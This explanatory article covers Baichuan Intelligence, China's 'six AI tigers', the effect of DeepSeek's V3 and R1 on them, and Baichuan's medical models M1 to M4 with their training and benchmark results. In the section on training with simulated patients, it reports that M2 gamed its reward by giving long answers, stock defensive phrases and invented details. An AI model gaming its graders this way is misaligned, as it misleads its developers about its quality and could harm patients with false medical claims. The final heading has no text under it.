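# Baichuan Intelligence, China's "six AI tigers" and the DeepSeek shock

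## The six start-ups and what DeepSeek's models changed for them

Baichuan Intelligence is an artificial intelligence company in Beijing, started in April 2023 by Wang Xiaochuan, the founder of the search company Sogou. He wanted to build a Chinese rival to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, but two years later Baichuan had dropped that aim and turned to medicine. Five other companies, most of them just as young, had the same ambition: Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun and 01.AI. The press calls the group the six AI tigers. In December 2024 and January 2025, another Chinese company, DeepSeek, released two models that anyone could download for free, which called the business of all six into question.

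The six set out to build general models, which are large language models meant for any task. The first and usually most expensive stage is pre-training, in which the model learns from a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which shorter post-training then adapts for particular uses. A developer can sell the finished model to companies and public bodies (enterprise business) or put it into apps for individuals (consumer business). Enterprise customers often connect through an API, a paid link between their own software and the model, at a price per million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A developer can also release a model with open weights, publishing its learned parameters for others to run. Journalists tend to call such models "open source", but *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) points out that DeepSeek kept back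 the training data, so the term does not strictly fit.

### Six companies at the end of 2024

The group's membership took time to settle. In April 2024, *China's 4 new 'AI tigers'* (Jiang) named Baichuan, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax, and contrasted them with four older "dragons" that worked mostly on face and image recognition. A month later, OODA Loop's *Four start-ups lead China's race to match OpenAI's ChatGPT* listed 01.AI instead of Baichuan, alongside the other three. In December, the American think tank ITIF (2024) listed five companies, leaving out StepFun. *Chinese AI Startups Make Gains in Challenge to U.S.-based OpenAI* (Liu and Han, 2025), a cover story from the financial magazine Caixin, named all six. The usual criterion for inclusion was a valuation above $1 billion, so the label mostly reflects which companies had raised money.

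The table below draws mainly on that story and on company profiles by the news site TechNode (2025). The information on StepFun's backers comes from The Korea Times' *Open-source models and fresh funding*. Sources differ by a few months on founding dates. For example, Caixin and TechNode both say Baichuan was founded in March 2023, while the headlines in DoNews' *百川智能* show Wang announcing the company on 10 April.

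| Company | Founder | Founded | Main backers | Main product | Planned income, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Tang Jie and Zhang Peng, from Tsinghua University | June 2019 | Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan, Ant, Xiaomi, state funds | GLM models, ChatGLM chatbot | Enterprise sales and API, plus a consumer chatbot |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie, formerly of SenseTime | December 2021 | Alibaba, Tencent | Talkie and Xingye (chat with AI characters), Hailuo AI (video) | Consumer: advertising and subscriptions |
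| Baichuan | Wang Xiaochuan, with Ru Liyun | April 2023 | Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi, state funds | Baichuan 4 model, Baixiaoying assistant | Enterprise contracts in health care, education and finance |
| Moonshot | Yang Zhilin | March or April 2023 | Technology groups and venture funds | Kimi chatbot | Consumer: Kimi's 36 million monthly users |
| StepFun | Jiang Daxin, formerly of Microsoft | April 2023 | Shanghai state capital, Tencent, Qiming, 5Y Capital | Step models, Yuewen assistant | Assistants for phone makers such as OPPO, plus its own apps |
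| 01.AI | Kai-Fu Lee, former head of Google China | March 2023 | Alibaba Cloud | Yi models | Enterprise: AI presenters for shops' live-stream sales, and API |

Little of this income had arrived. Zhipu's chatbot had 25 million users and earned over 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) a year. Caixin heard that MiniMax had reached $70 million in annual recurring revenue, but the growth rate in *After tech giants, a new cohort of "AI tigers" finds footing* (Lin, 2026) implies only about $30 million of actual revenue in 2024. Baichuan had begun selling in earnest about six months before the Caixin story. In the first week of January 2025, it was planning to expand in three industries at once, and Ru, its co-founder, expected orders worth 1 to 2 billion yuan that year and a doubling of staff to about 800.

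Baichuan was well funded. Wang started it with $50 million in seed capital. In October 2023 it announced a $300 million round from investors including Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, and in July 2024 it announced another of 5 billion yuan (about $690 million). DoNews gives a valuation of 20 billion yuan for the July round, while Liu and Han give the same figure for the round Baichuan opened next. The Chinese original of *Chinese AI Startups Make Gains in Challenge to U.S.-based OpenAI* (Liu, 2025) lists Baichuan among four of the six start-ups valued at more than 20 billion yuan.

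An industry source told Liu and Han that a general model needed retraining every three months to stay competitive, at about 300 million yuan each time. At that rate, Baichuan's entire July round of five billion yuan would pay for sixteen training runs, or four years' worth, if it spent nothing on salaries or serving customers. Some of its investors were also competitors. As Fortune (2024) noted, Alibaba and Tencent had each backed both Zhipu and Baichuan, while Alibaba was building its own model into its cloud business.

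### DeepSeek and the price war of May 2024

DeepSeek's money came from High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund owned by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. It never became a tiger because it sold no shares to venture investors and so had no valuation for newspapers to report. Chinese journalists still knew of it. The interviewer in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translation of a July 2024 conversation with Liang, counted seven large-model start-ups in China and described DeepSeek as the only one that had neither raised outside capital nor built a consumer app. Liang said he had no plans to raise outside capital and that his real difficulty was the American ban on shipments of advanced chips.

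By then DeepSeek had already hurt the others once, with its V2 model. KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China* dates the model to 6 May 2024, and Yicai Global's *Tencent, iFlytek Join China's LLM Price War* dates the start of the price cuts to the same day. The Korea Times gives July 2024, but that is the month of the interview. DeepSeek charged 1 yuan per million tokens of input and 2 yuan per million of output, while Baidu charged 120 yuan for its best model. Two design changes made this possible. One was a new form of attention (the part of the network that relates each word to the words before it) that needed 5 to 13 percent of the usual memory. The other was a "mixture of experts", in which only a few of the network's many sub-networks work on any given token.

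Zhipu followed on 11 May, cutting one model from 5 yuan to 1. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, set a price of 0.8 yuan on 15 May. On 21 May Alibaba cut a model from 20 yuan to 0.5, and four hours later Baidu made two of its models free. Liang gives a slightly different account, in which Zhipu had cut only an entry-level product and ByteDance was the first to match him with a flagship. The prices support his account. When Zhipu made a second cut in June, TechNode (2024) reported that its GLM-4 model would cost 0.10 yuan per thousand tokens, which is still 100 yuan per million. 01.AI declined to join in and kept its price at 20 yuan.

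API prices had been under pressure for eight months when V3 appeared, and much of that pressure came from ByteDance. ByteDance was also already competing with the start-ups in consumer apps. Moonshot's Kimi led the field until ByteDance launched its Doubao assistant in May 2024 and promoted it through its video platform, Douyin. By September Doubao had 42 million monthly users and was the largest AI app in China. When Liang was asked in July how the other six would end up, he said that "two or three may survive."

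### V3 and R1

DeepSeek (2024) announced V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, on 26 December. The model uses 37 billion of those parameters for each token. In the tests reported in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it beat every other open model and performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the best American models of that year.

R1 followed on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek (2025) published it under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use and further training. Its API price was $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. VentureBeat compared this with the $15 and $60 that OpenAI charged for its own reasoning model, o1, about 27 times as much. R1 solved 79.8 percent of the problems on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition,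 and o1 solved 79.2 percent. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, o1 led by 75.7 percent to 71.5.

How DeepSeek trained R1 mattered to the six start-ups about as much as the model's scores. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the researchers gave V3's base model mathematics, coding and logic problems whose answers a program can check, and rewarded it for correct final answers and for keeping to a set format, without showing it any worked examples. Accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The released R1 had further rounds of training, partly because the first version's writing was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek then used R1's output to train six small models, built on base models from Alibaba and Meta, and published those too. This showed publicly that a company could make a good reasoning model from a base model that another company had pre-trained.

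### What DeepSeek's $5.576 million covers

The number that travelled furthest was the cost of V3. The technical report gets to it by adding up the hours that DeepSeek's Nvidia H800 chips (GPUs) spent on the final training run:

- pre-training: 2,664,000 GPU hours
- extending the length of text the model can handle: 119,000
- post-training: 5,000
- total: 2,788,000 GPU hours, which at an assumed rent of $2 an hour makes $5.576 million

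The reported GPU hours are believable. DeepSeek's cluster had 2,048 of the chips, which provide 49,152 GPU hours a day, so pre-training would have taken 54 days. This matches the report's figure of less than two months. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas for the computation that a model of this size and design needs, and estimates about 2.5 million GPU hours.

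The dollar figure covers much less than most people assumed. DeepSeek states that it excludes earlier research and the trial runs that tested architectures, algorithms and data. It also uses a rental price for the chips instead of the purchase price, and it leaves out salaries and the cost of the R1-type model from which V3 learned some of its reasoning. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an American open model, describes the kind of work such figures omit. The model's developers had to repeat parts of post-training at several settings to find one that worked, evaluate the results at each stage, and wait out days of cluster failures.

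Even so, V3's training run was cheap by the standards of the time. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU hours, which would cost about $62 million at the same $2 an hour. The 300 million yuan that Caixin's source gave for a Chinese training run is about $41 million, though that figure may include things DeepSeek left out. But there had been cheap runs in China before. TechNode reports that 01.AI trained its Yi-Lightning model in 2024 on 2,000 GPUs in a month and a half, which is about 2.2 million GPU hours, fewer than V3 needed. The six had never before faced a free model at this level from a Chinese competitor that did not need the revenue.

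R1 added 147,000 GPU hours, or $294,000 at the same rental rate, to the cost of V3. That is about 5 percent of the V3 figure, and it excludes preparatory experiments on a smaller model. For a start-up deciding where to spend its money, the R1 figure was probably more awkward than the V3 one, because V3, which made up about 95 percent of the combined cost, could now be downloaded.

### How a free model hurts a company that sells models

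The evidence is best on prices. A large cloud company can sell model access at cost because, as KrASIA explains, the model attracts customers to its other services. A start-up has no other services, so it has to recover the cost of training from token sales. At DeepSeek's 2024 price of 2 yuan per million tokens, recovering the cost of a 300 million yuan training run would mean selling 150 trillion tokens, even if running the model cost nothing. By comparison, Doubao's model, with ByteDance's whole audience behind it, was handling 4 trillion tokens a day in December 2024. Open weights make it even harder for start-ups to recover their costs, since any cloud company can host V3 and charge only for the computing. Still, prices fell mostly in May 2024, and DeepSeek's own price went up after V3. TechNode (2025) reported that the output price would rise from 2 yuan to 8 yuan per million tokens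 on 9 February, when an introductory offer ended. Companies cut prices again in 2026, after DeepSeek's V4, and Xiaomi lowered one model's price by up to 99 percent, according to eWeek's *DeepSeek V4 Pushes China's AI Rivals to Slash Prices*.

V3 and R1 probably hurt the tigers' enterprise sales, though this is an inference. A bank or hospital that wants a model on its own machines can install either one without paying for the model, so a supplier can charge only for fitting it to the customer's data and systems. Herry Han, an investor in Baichuan, had warned before R1 that enterprise work in China tends to have high delivery costs and low margins. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports 10.9 million downloads of R1 by September 2025, which shows that demand was large but not which customers dropped a tiger's model to use it.

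DeepSeek also competed with the start-ups' consumer apps. It put R1 on its own chat site on the day of release, which gave people who had used Kimi or Baixiaoying for general questions an obvious reason to try it. It is uncertain how many switched, and for how long. The documented loss came in 2024, before R1's release, when Kimi lost its position to Doubao.

If a free base model is as good as the one a start-up is about to train, the start-up's investors will ask why it should spend 300 million yuan every quarter on its own. That argument is hard to fault, and it applies most strongly to companies whose models had fallen behind V3. But the investors known to have been alarmed in January 2025 were shareholders in listed technology companies, who, according to CTV News, feared for the dominance of Nvidia and other leaders. The evidence about the six is more general. The Information wrote that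 they faced "a real test for survival", and The Korea Times that V3 and R1 raised existential questions for many Chinese developers. At least one of the six could still raise money. At the beginning of March 2025, Zhipu announced another 1 billion yuan in funding, part of it from the city government of Hangzhou, where DeepSeek has its offices.

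## How Baichuan gave up general models, 2024–2025

Baichuan began by releasing its models with open weights. The first, a Chinese and English model, came out in June 2023, two months after Wang announced the company. A second generation followed in September, and Wang said it had overtaken Llama 2, Meta's open model of that summer. Headlines on DoNews show that Baichuan turned to paying customers that autumn. On 30 October it entered the enterprise business with Baichuan2-192K, which could take in 350,000 Chinese characters at once. In December it added an API with a searchable knowledge base, for companies that wanted a customised model.

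### Baichuan 4, Baixiaoying and the finance business

Baichuan released its general model Baichuan 4 and its first assistant app, Baixiaoying, on 22 May 2024. The timing was unlucky, because Alibaba and Baidu had joined the price war the day before and ByteDance was starting to promote Doubao.

Baichuan's chatbot, Baixiaoying, reportedly never had more than 5,000 users a day. Even if they were different people every day, that would be 150,000 users a month, compared with 36 million for Moonshot's Kimi. Baichuan therefore had almost no consumer business to lose when DeepSeek put R1 on its own chat site in January 2025.

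Enterprise sales went better. TMTPost's *百川最后一位联创离职，王小川是如何掉队的* (2026), an article on how Wang fell behind, cites one of several former employees interviewed, who said that Baichuan's API revenue passed 100 million yuan in 2024, helped by finance customers, and that its total revenue was far higher than that of Zhipu and the other model companies. The comparison is doubtful. Baichuan would have needed a lot of other income to be far ahead, since 100 million yuan is about $14 million, roughly half of what MiniMax seems to have earned that year. The API revenue was also only a third of the cost of one training run, according to Caixin's industry source.

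Baichuan kept adding products until the end of 2024. In October it released Omni, a multimodal model (one that handles images and sound as well as text), and a set of tools to help companies use language models. Baichuan4-Finance, a model for the finance industry, came out in December. Hong Tao, the co-founder who had built the sales organisation, left the same month, citing personal reasons. His colleague Ru Liyun was still optimistic in the first week of January, expecting 2025 orders worth at least ten times the API revenue that the former employee remembered, though orders take time to become revenue.

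### From the February meeting to the April letter

On 17 February 2025, four weeks after R1's release, Baichuan reportedly held a company meeting about DeepSeek. Two days later it began to break up its enterprise business. According to Pandaily's *Baichuan AI Adjustment Disbanded Its Financial Team, Focusing on AI Healthcare* (2025), it moved the prompt engineers, who write the instructions that fit a model to a customer's task, into the group responsible for algorithms and consumer products. On 3 March it dissolved the enterprise team that served mainly banks and other finance companies. TechNode's *Chinese AI startup Baichuan shifts focus to core business* (2025), citing the Chinese outlet 36Kr, reported that the employees signed their termination agreements that day.

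The finance cuts are the best-established part of the story because Baichuan confirmed them to the South China Morning Post. In the version that The Korea Times reprinted, the company said it wanted to "concentrate resources and focus on our core medical businesses." Pandaily's version of the statement adds that the cuts followed "established plans". Any such plans were either very new or unknown to Ru, who two months earlier had been counting on expanding in three industries, including finance.

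36Kr also reported, citing unnamed sources, that Baichuan had stopped training base models, which Baichuan's press office denied. By 8 March, DoNews had gone further, with a headline saying that Baichuan was abandoning its enterprise business, focusing entirely on medicine and training no new general model.

The denial and the report may both be partly right. Baichuan trained its first medical model, M1, released in early 2025, from scratch on 20 trillion tokens that included general text. A spokesman could therefore truthfully deny that base-model training had stopped, even if the company was giving up general models. The report held up well as a forecast, since every new Baichuan model in DoNews' list after March 2025 is a medical one. The part about enterprise business was too broad, because Baichuan still hopes to sell medical services to hospitals and drug companies.

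Wang formally announced the change in an open letter on 10 April 2025, the company's second anniversary. According to Bloomberg Law's *Chinese AI Startup Baichuan Pivots to Health as Rivalry Heats Up* (2025), he wrote that Baichuan would use its models to help doctors and researchers with diagnosis and treatment, and to advance clinical medicine and epidemiology. TMTPost reports that he told all staff in a letter that month that Baichuan had expanded into too many areas and had to pull back.

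A larger reorganisation began the same month. TMTPost says it cut the staff to 300 at most and removed layers of management, so that only ten or so people now report to Wang. In January, Ru had planned to double the workforce to about 800, which implies that Baichuan then had about 400 employees. It therefore lost at least a quarter of its staff that year.

### The departures

All five co-founders who had joined Wang eventually left. ITBear's *百川智能联合创始人茹立云离职创业* (2026) gives their roles and the dates of the first four exits, and ifeng's *百川智能联创全员出走，王小川孤军奋战* (2026) gives the same months.

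| Co-founder | Responsible for | Left | Went on to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Tao | Sales and large customers | December 2024 | Not known |
| Jiao Ke | Consumer products | March 2025 | Laifu, an AI radio app |
| Chen Weipeng | Training general base models | March 2025 | An AI start-up |
| Xie Jian | Reinforcement learning and post-training | July 2025 | Not known |
| Ru Liyun | Co-president | Reported July 2026 | President of Huichen, a listed company |

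Chen's exit lends some support to 36Kr's report, because he was in charge of training general base models and left in the month when unnamed sources said that the training had stopped. Two vice-presidents, Deng Jiang and Li Shizheng, also left in March. Deng's exit is easy to understand, since he had run the finance business. But Li had been in charge of developing medical models and selling them to hospitals and drug companies, which Baichuan was then calling its core business. ITBear links both exits to cuts and reorganisation in the finance and medical divisions. If so, Baichuan was also rebuilding its medical business under other people while "focusing on medicine".

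When news of Xie's departure broke in July 2025, AI Proem's *"Four Tigers" Fate Divides, Big Tech Rejoices, Manus Moves to Singapore* (2025) suggested it could be "the beginning of the end for Baichuan as a serious contender" in language models. That was a reasonable reading, although Wang had already said publicly that he was taking the company in a different direction.

Ru stayed longest, until about fifteen months after the letter. ITBear reported in July 2026 that it had heard he would start a company working on large models and world models (models that predict how an environment changes). The same day, 中金在线's *慧辰股份双线发力AI赛道* (2026) reported that he had become president of Huichen (慧辰股份), a company listed on Shanghai's STAR market, and was responsible for new business in AI applications and computing resources.

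With Ru gone, none of the senior executives Wang had brought from Sogou remained. He soon hired another former colleague. At the beginning of September, ITBear's *王小川引入新合伙人，前搜狗市场负责人董璐加盟* (2026) reported, citing an industry insider, that Dong Lu had joined as a partner. She had headed marketing at Sogou and worked with Wang for nearly seven years. Her job at Baichuan covers marketing and fundraising.

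### The dispute inside the company

According to TMTPost, almost all the co-founders opposed the move to medicine, but Wang, who had a veto as chief executive, went ahead anyway. A person close to him said that nobody could persuade him because he trusted his own judgment more. ifeng's article gives the same account and adds that the co-founders thought Baichuan would be giving up a large market and damaging its chances of a stock market listing. The article appeared five days after TMTPost's and gives no source for the dispute, so it may not be independent confirmation.

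TMTPost places the revolt at the time of the April letter, but Hong, Jiao and Chen had left by then, so only Xie and Ru remained to object. Either the opposition was much smaller than "almost all" or, more likely, most of it came earlier. Several former employees told TMTPost that people at Baichuan were already arguing in 2024 about whether to continue with general models. Ru himself proposed concentrating on models for writing software.

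Both camps had a case. Those who wanted to continue could point to the API revenue and the prospect of a listing in 2025 or 2026. One former employee thought Baichuan might have become the first Chinese model company to go public. A listing would also have raised money when private investors were reluctant to pay a higher price for the shares.

Any founders who supported Wang could have answered that the money might buy nothing lasting. Someone who worked on pre-training at a large Chinese technology company described this fear to TMTPost in 2026, though by then the outcome was known. A start-up would spend heavily to match GPT-4, and then OpenAI or another large company would release an equally good model with open weights. That is close to what DeepSeek did with V3.

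Hindsight probably colours the critics' account as well. Several former employees called Wang "conservative", and some thought his experience with earlier companies had left him unwilling to bet everything, but they said this after Zhipu and MiniMax had gone public. In early 2025 it would have been much harder to tell whether he was being too cautious or sensible.

### Did DeepSeek cause the retreat?

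Much of the English-language coverage treats the pivot as a response to DeepSeek. Bloomberg Law called it a shift to survive in a market that DeepSeek had transformed, and AI Proem wrote that R1 had forced China's "four tigers" to change direction one by one. The timing supports this view. In the first week of January 2025 Baichuan was preparing to expand, and two months later it was dismissing the finance team for which it had just built a model. No other known event in those weeks explains such a quick reversal. Baichuan's finance business was also exposed to competition from R1, which banks could now install for free.

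Baichuan began moving away from general models before DeepSeek's releases, so those releases cannot explain how the shift started. By then, Baixiaoying had not found users, and Hong had left. According to insiders, pre-training at Baichuan had nearly stopped by the middle of 2024, and the company began to prioritize medicine that August, a month after it announced its 5 billion yuan round. Preparing 20 trillion tokens and training M1 on them takes months, so Baichuan must have committed itself to a medical model well before R1 appeared.

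Grace Shao, the founder of AI Proem, told the South China Morning Post in March 2025 that many Chinese start-ups had begun to pivot towards consumer apps before DeepSeek released R1.

The alternative explanation is that Baichuan was already falling behind, and in 2024 there was good reason to doubt that any start-up could keep up. TMTPost cites an earlier estimate that matching GPT-4 would cost a Chinese company at least $40 to 50 million. In March 2024 the venture capitalist Zhu Xiaohu said he would not invest in any Chinese large-model company, because they lacked both uses for their models and data of their own. On this account, the price war and training costs had made Baichuan's general model uncompetitive before DeepSeek released V3. That explains why no stronger general model followed Baichuan 4, and why the company was looking at medicine so soon after raising money.

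It does not explain the expansion plans of January 2025. A company can sell finance and education models for some time on an ageing base model, but it would hardly plan to double its staff if it thought the business was finished. The claim about pre-training comes from unnamed insiders and, taken literally, conflicts with M1, which needed a great deal of pre-training. It makes sense if they meant general models.

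Wang explains the change differently, saying that he always wanted to build AI doctors and that investors wanted a general model. Some evidence supports this. ifeng quotes him as saying, when he founded Baichuan, that he would devote the next twenty years to the life sciences and medicine. TMTPost reports that he personally invested in Xiaolu, a Chinese medicine business that Alibaba Health later bought, and was involved in DeepCare, which applies AI to dentistry. His interest best explains why Baichuan chose medicine even though its enterprise revenue came largely from finance and one of its co-founders was arguing for software.

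Wang's claim that he had wanted to build AI doctors since 2023 is a weak explanation for the timing. Even if it is true, he spent two years on general models, a consumer assistant and a finance business before he narrowed the company. He also talked as if he meant to compete with OpenAI, promising to be one step behind it in ideals and three steps ahead in putting models to use. His account also suits him because it presents a retreat as a return to the original plan. R1 may have helped him by weakening investors' case for funding a general model at Baichuan, but there is no direct evidence of what they told him.

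The most likely account combines these explanations. Baichuan's general model fell behind in 2024, more because of ByteDance, Alibaba and the cost of training than because of V3 or R1. Wang's interests then determined the company's direction. DeepSeek sped up the process and probably ended the finance business, which Baichuan had still been building up in December. Without R1, Baichuan might have kept selling to both banks and hospitals for another year or more, but it is harder to believe that it would have caught up with the leading general models.

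Baichuan also still had money. An estimate from March 2025 put its funds at more than 3 billion yuan, which would have covered two and a half years of retraining at the rate Caixin's source described, before any other costs. The estimate is unaudited, but even half that amount would have left Baichuan time to try again. So the company could still have paid for another general model despite DeepSeek, but Wang decided early, while it still had funds, that another one would be a poor use of the money.

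By May 2026 he was giving a different explanation. He told reporters that his biggest mistake was pursuing too many lines of work at once, so that general models, medicine, technology and sales all competed for a young company's limited resources. He did not regret leaving the race to build general models. Staying was an option, he said, but even a glamorous stock market listing would not have made him less anxious.

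Two months later TMTPost relayed a report that Baichuan was testing Nia Teams, a workplace platform where people and AI systems work together. As described, the platform is unrelated to medicine.

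## Baichuan's medical models and what they have achieved

Since early 2025, Baichuan has released four generations of medical models, M1 to M4. They have scored well in tests, most of which Baichuan ran itself. There is much less evidence about how the models affect patients.

### From M1 to M4

| Model | Released | Parameters | Base model | Training | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | Early 2025 | 14 billion in the smaller version | Baichuan's own | From scratch, on 20 trillion tokens | Smaller version open |
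| M2 | August 2025 | 32 billion | Alibaba's Qwen2.5 | Medical text, worked examples, then practice on simulated patients | Open |
| M3 | January 2026 | 235 billion | Alibaba's Qwen3 | Several specialist models, merged into one; penalties for false claims | Open |
| M4 | Shown May 2026, results in June | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Practice inside the software that also runs the model for users | Closed, sold through an API |

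*Baichuan-M1* (2025) contrasts training from scratch with the usual method of adapting an existing general model to medicine. Six months later, Baichuan had switched to the usual method. In *Baichuan-M2*, Dou, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from an open Alibaba model and trained it further on medical, general and mathematical text in the ratio 2:2:1. They then trained it on two million worked examples, about a fifth of them medical. Their main tool for writing out the reasoning in the harder examples was DeepSeek's R1, which had probably helped to end Baichuan's finance business.

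M3 also starts from an Alibaba model, according to Baichuan AI's model card, *Baichuan-M3-235B*. This supports 36Kr's disputed report that Baichuan had stopped training base models. Baichuan's medical training still adds a good deal. M3 scored 65.1 on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, compared with 55.2 for an Alibaba Qwen3 model of the same size. M3 may have started from a different version of that model, so the gap is only a rough measure of what the training added.

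M4 is as much a software system as a model. *Baichuan-M4* (Yang, Dou, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that keeps a long-term record of each patient, passes tasks such as literature searches to helper models, and blocks actions that break clinical rules. Only confirmed facts, such as a diagnosis or a severe allergy, enter the long-term record.

### How M2 and M3 learned to question a patient

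DeepSeek could train R1 on problems whose answers a program can check. A medical consultation is harder to grade, because patients leave things out and a doctor has to decide what to ask. Baichuan addresses this with a simulated patient and a list of weighted criteria.

A language model plays the patient, working from a real medical record with the identifying details removed. For M2, Baichuan also gave each patient a personality and social background, so a patient short of money might refuse an expensive treatment. One component writes the patient's replies. Another checks them against the record so that the patient doesn't invent symptoms or volunteer facts the medical model hasn't asked about. A third decides when the conversation is over.

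A language model drafts the criteria, and doctors pick the ones that suit the case and give each a weight between -10 and 10. Another model then learns from these examples to write criteria for new cases. In a test on 100 cases, its criteria matched the doctors' choices 92.7 percent of the time, though GPT-4.1 made the comparison and two criteria counted as a match if they assessed the same thing.

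A grading model reads the consultation and decides whether each criterion applies. Dou, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Baichuan-M3*, turn the results into a reward between 0 and 1:

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i a_i - \sum_{w_i<0} w_i}{\sum_i |w_i|}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $a_i$ is 1 if the criterion applies and 0 if it does not.

Baichuan promotes M4 with the case of a man whose foot hurt late at night, which 杨 (2026), in *百川发布新一代医疗增强大模型 M4*, relays from the company. Suppose that a simulated patient has the same complaint and that the criteria are as follows (both criteria and weights are invented for illustration):

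- asks where the pain is and when it began: +8
- asks about injury: +5
- asks about fever or broken skin, which may point to an infection: +9
- asks about alcohol and earlier uric acid tests: +6
- names a diagnosis before asking about infection: -10

The absolute weights add up to 38. A model that diagnoses gout immediately meets only the last criterion and gets (-10 + 10)/38, which is 0. If it asks everything except the infection question before diagnosing gout, it gets (19 - 10 + 10)/38, or 0.5. A model that asks all the questions first gets 1. During training, the model attempts the same case several times, and the algorithm makes the behaviour in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The model therefore learns to ask questions before it gives a diagnosis, without being shown the right questions for that patient.

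A single score for the whole consultation has a weakness, which is that it rewards bad questions along with good ones. When Baichuan trained a model this way, it met more criteria but also repeated itself more. Penalising the whole consultation for repetition fixed that, but the questions no longer followed logically from one another. For M3, Baichuan therefore graded each exchange between patient and model separately:

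$$A_j = \frac{\gamma_j R - \mu}{\sigma}$$

$A_j$ determines how strongly training encourages or discourages exchange $j$. $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for all attempts at the case, before any penalties. (The published formula also includes a tiny constant to prevent division by zero.) The factor $\gamma_j$ is 1 for a faultless exchange, about 0.9 for one with stiff wording and about 0.1 for one that repeats a question.

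Suppose the foot-pain consultation scores 0.8, and the attempts average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2. An exchange with no faults then gets (0.8 - 0.6)/0.2 = +1. If the model asks about injury twice, the repeated question gets (0.08 - 0.6)/0.2 = -2.6. Training therefore discourages the repetition while still reinforcing the rest of the conversation.

Asking questions is the first of four stages in M3's training. The model then lists possible diagnoses, chooses tests and gives a final diagnosis. Each stage has its own reward, and a consultation moves on only if it scores above a threshold, so the model is not trained to diagnose from a badly taken history.

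M3's developers say M2 had learned to raise its score with long answers, defensive stock phrases and invented details, because its scoring criteria depended only on the question and were predictable. For M3 they added criteria aimed at faults in the model's own recent answers, had doctors check them, and dropped each one once the fault disappeared. They also stopped using talkative simulated patients because they made the consultations hard to reproduce. M3's simulated patient is surely less varied than real patients. It mostly just answers questions, although a quarter of the cases begin with an interruption, such as an anxious question about how serious the illness is.

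### HealthBench scores

HealthBench contains 5,000 realistic conversations, and 262 doctors wrote 48,562 criteria for grading replies to them. The tested model writes the next reply in each conversation. A grading model then awards points for each criterion the reply meets and deducts points for harmful or unwanted content. The score is the share of available points earned, averaged over all conversations. HealthBench Hard is a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations.

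The table gives the results that Baichuan published. The hallucination rate is the share of false or doubtful medical claims in a model's answers.

| Model | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan M2 | 60.1 | 34.7 | 8.4% |
| Baichuan M3 | 65.1 | 44.4 | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.2-High | 63.3 | 42.0 | 3.8% |
| Baichuan M4 | 68.6 | 15.9 points above GPT-5.5 | 3.3% |
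| GPT-5.5 | More than 10 points below M4 | 15.9 points below M4 | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Below GPT-5.5 | Below GPT-5.5 | 6.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Below GPT-5.5 | Below GPT-5.5 | 9.8% |

M2's result is impressive for its size. Baichuan lists OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which has almost four times as many parameters, at 57.6. Baichuan's claims about its later models call for more caution. It called M3's 44.4 on HealthBench Hard a new record, but the *Baichuan-M2* paper had already reported 46.2 for OpenAI's GPT-5. The M3 model card also gives the gain over M2 as 28 percentage points, but the actual gain is 9.7 points, or 28 percent.

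M4's lead of more than 10 points over GPT-5.5 is also odd, because it puts GPT-5.5 below 58.6, at least 4.7 points lower than the older GPT-5.2-High scored in Baichuan's January tests. OpenAI's newer model may be worse at medical conversations, but it seems more likely that the test conditions differed. M4's lead over GPT-5.2-High's January score is 5.3 points.

A more basic reason for caution is that Baichuan trains its models the same way HealthBench tests them, with a language model grading answers against weighted criteria. Nothing suggests that Baichuan trained on HealthBench's questions, but its models have had a lot of practice at scoring well with this kind of grader. Some of their advantage over general models may come from that practice rather than from being better at medicine.

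In one of Baichuan's comparisons, doctors judged answers by M2 and gpt-oss-120b on 57 complex cases that came from leading Chinese hospitals and had no definitive correct answer. They preferred M2's communication in 67 percent of evaluations, but its diagnosis in only 43 percent and its safety in 34 percent. Baichuan says M2 was ahead on all three, so the doctors must often have seen no difference in diagnosis or safety.

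The M4 comparison dates from June 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger general models, which may well have overtaken it.

### What a hallucination rate of 3.3 percent means

To measure hallucinations, Baichuan splits each answer into separate medical claims and has a search program check them against medical sources. A refuted claim counts as 1 and an uncertain one as 0.5, and the hallucination rate is the total divided by the number of claims. M3's rate is 3.5 percent, with 2.45 percent of claims refuted and 2.07 percent uncertain. GPT-5.2-High's rate is 3.8 percent. A slightly smaller share of its claims were refuted (2.37 percent), and it scored worse than M3 only because more of its claims were uncertain.

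These rates are low, but medical answers contain many claims. Answers in one of Baichuan's tests apparently averaged about 47 claims, and with that many, an M3 answer would contain roughly one refuted claim. Many such errors would be harmless, but a wrong dose might harm a patient.

M4's rate is only slightly better than M3's and worse than the 2.6 percent that Baichuan reported for M3 Plus in January. M3 Plus probably did better because it could look things up. National Business Daily called it "evidence-enhanced" in a headline that accompanies 可's *百川发布新一代医疗增强大模型 M4* (2026), whereas Baichuan tested M3 without tools. If Baichuan tested M4 the same way as M3, M3 Plus's 2.6 percent and M4's 3.3 percent measure different things.

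### Baichuan's own tests

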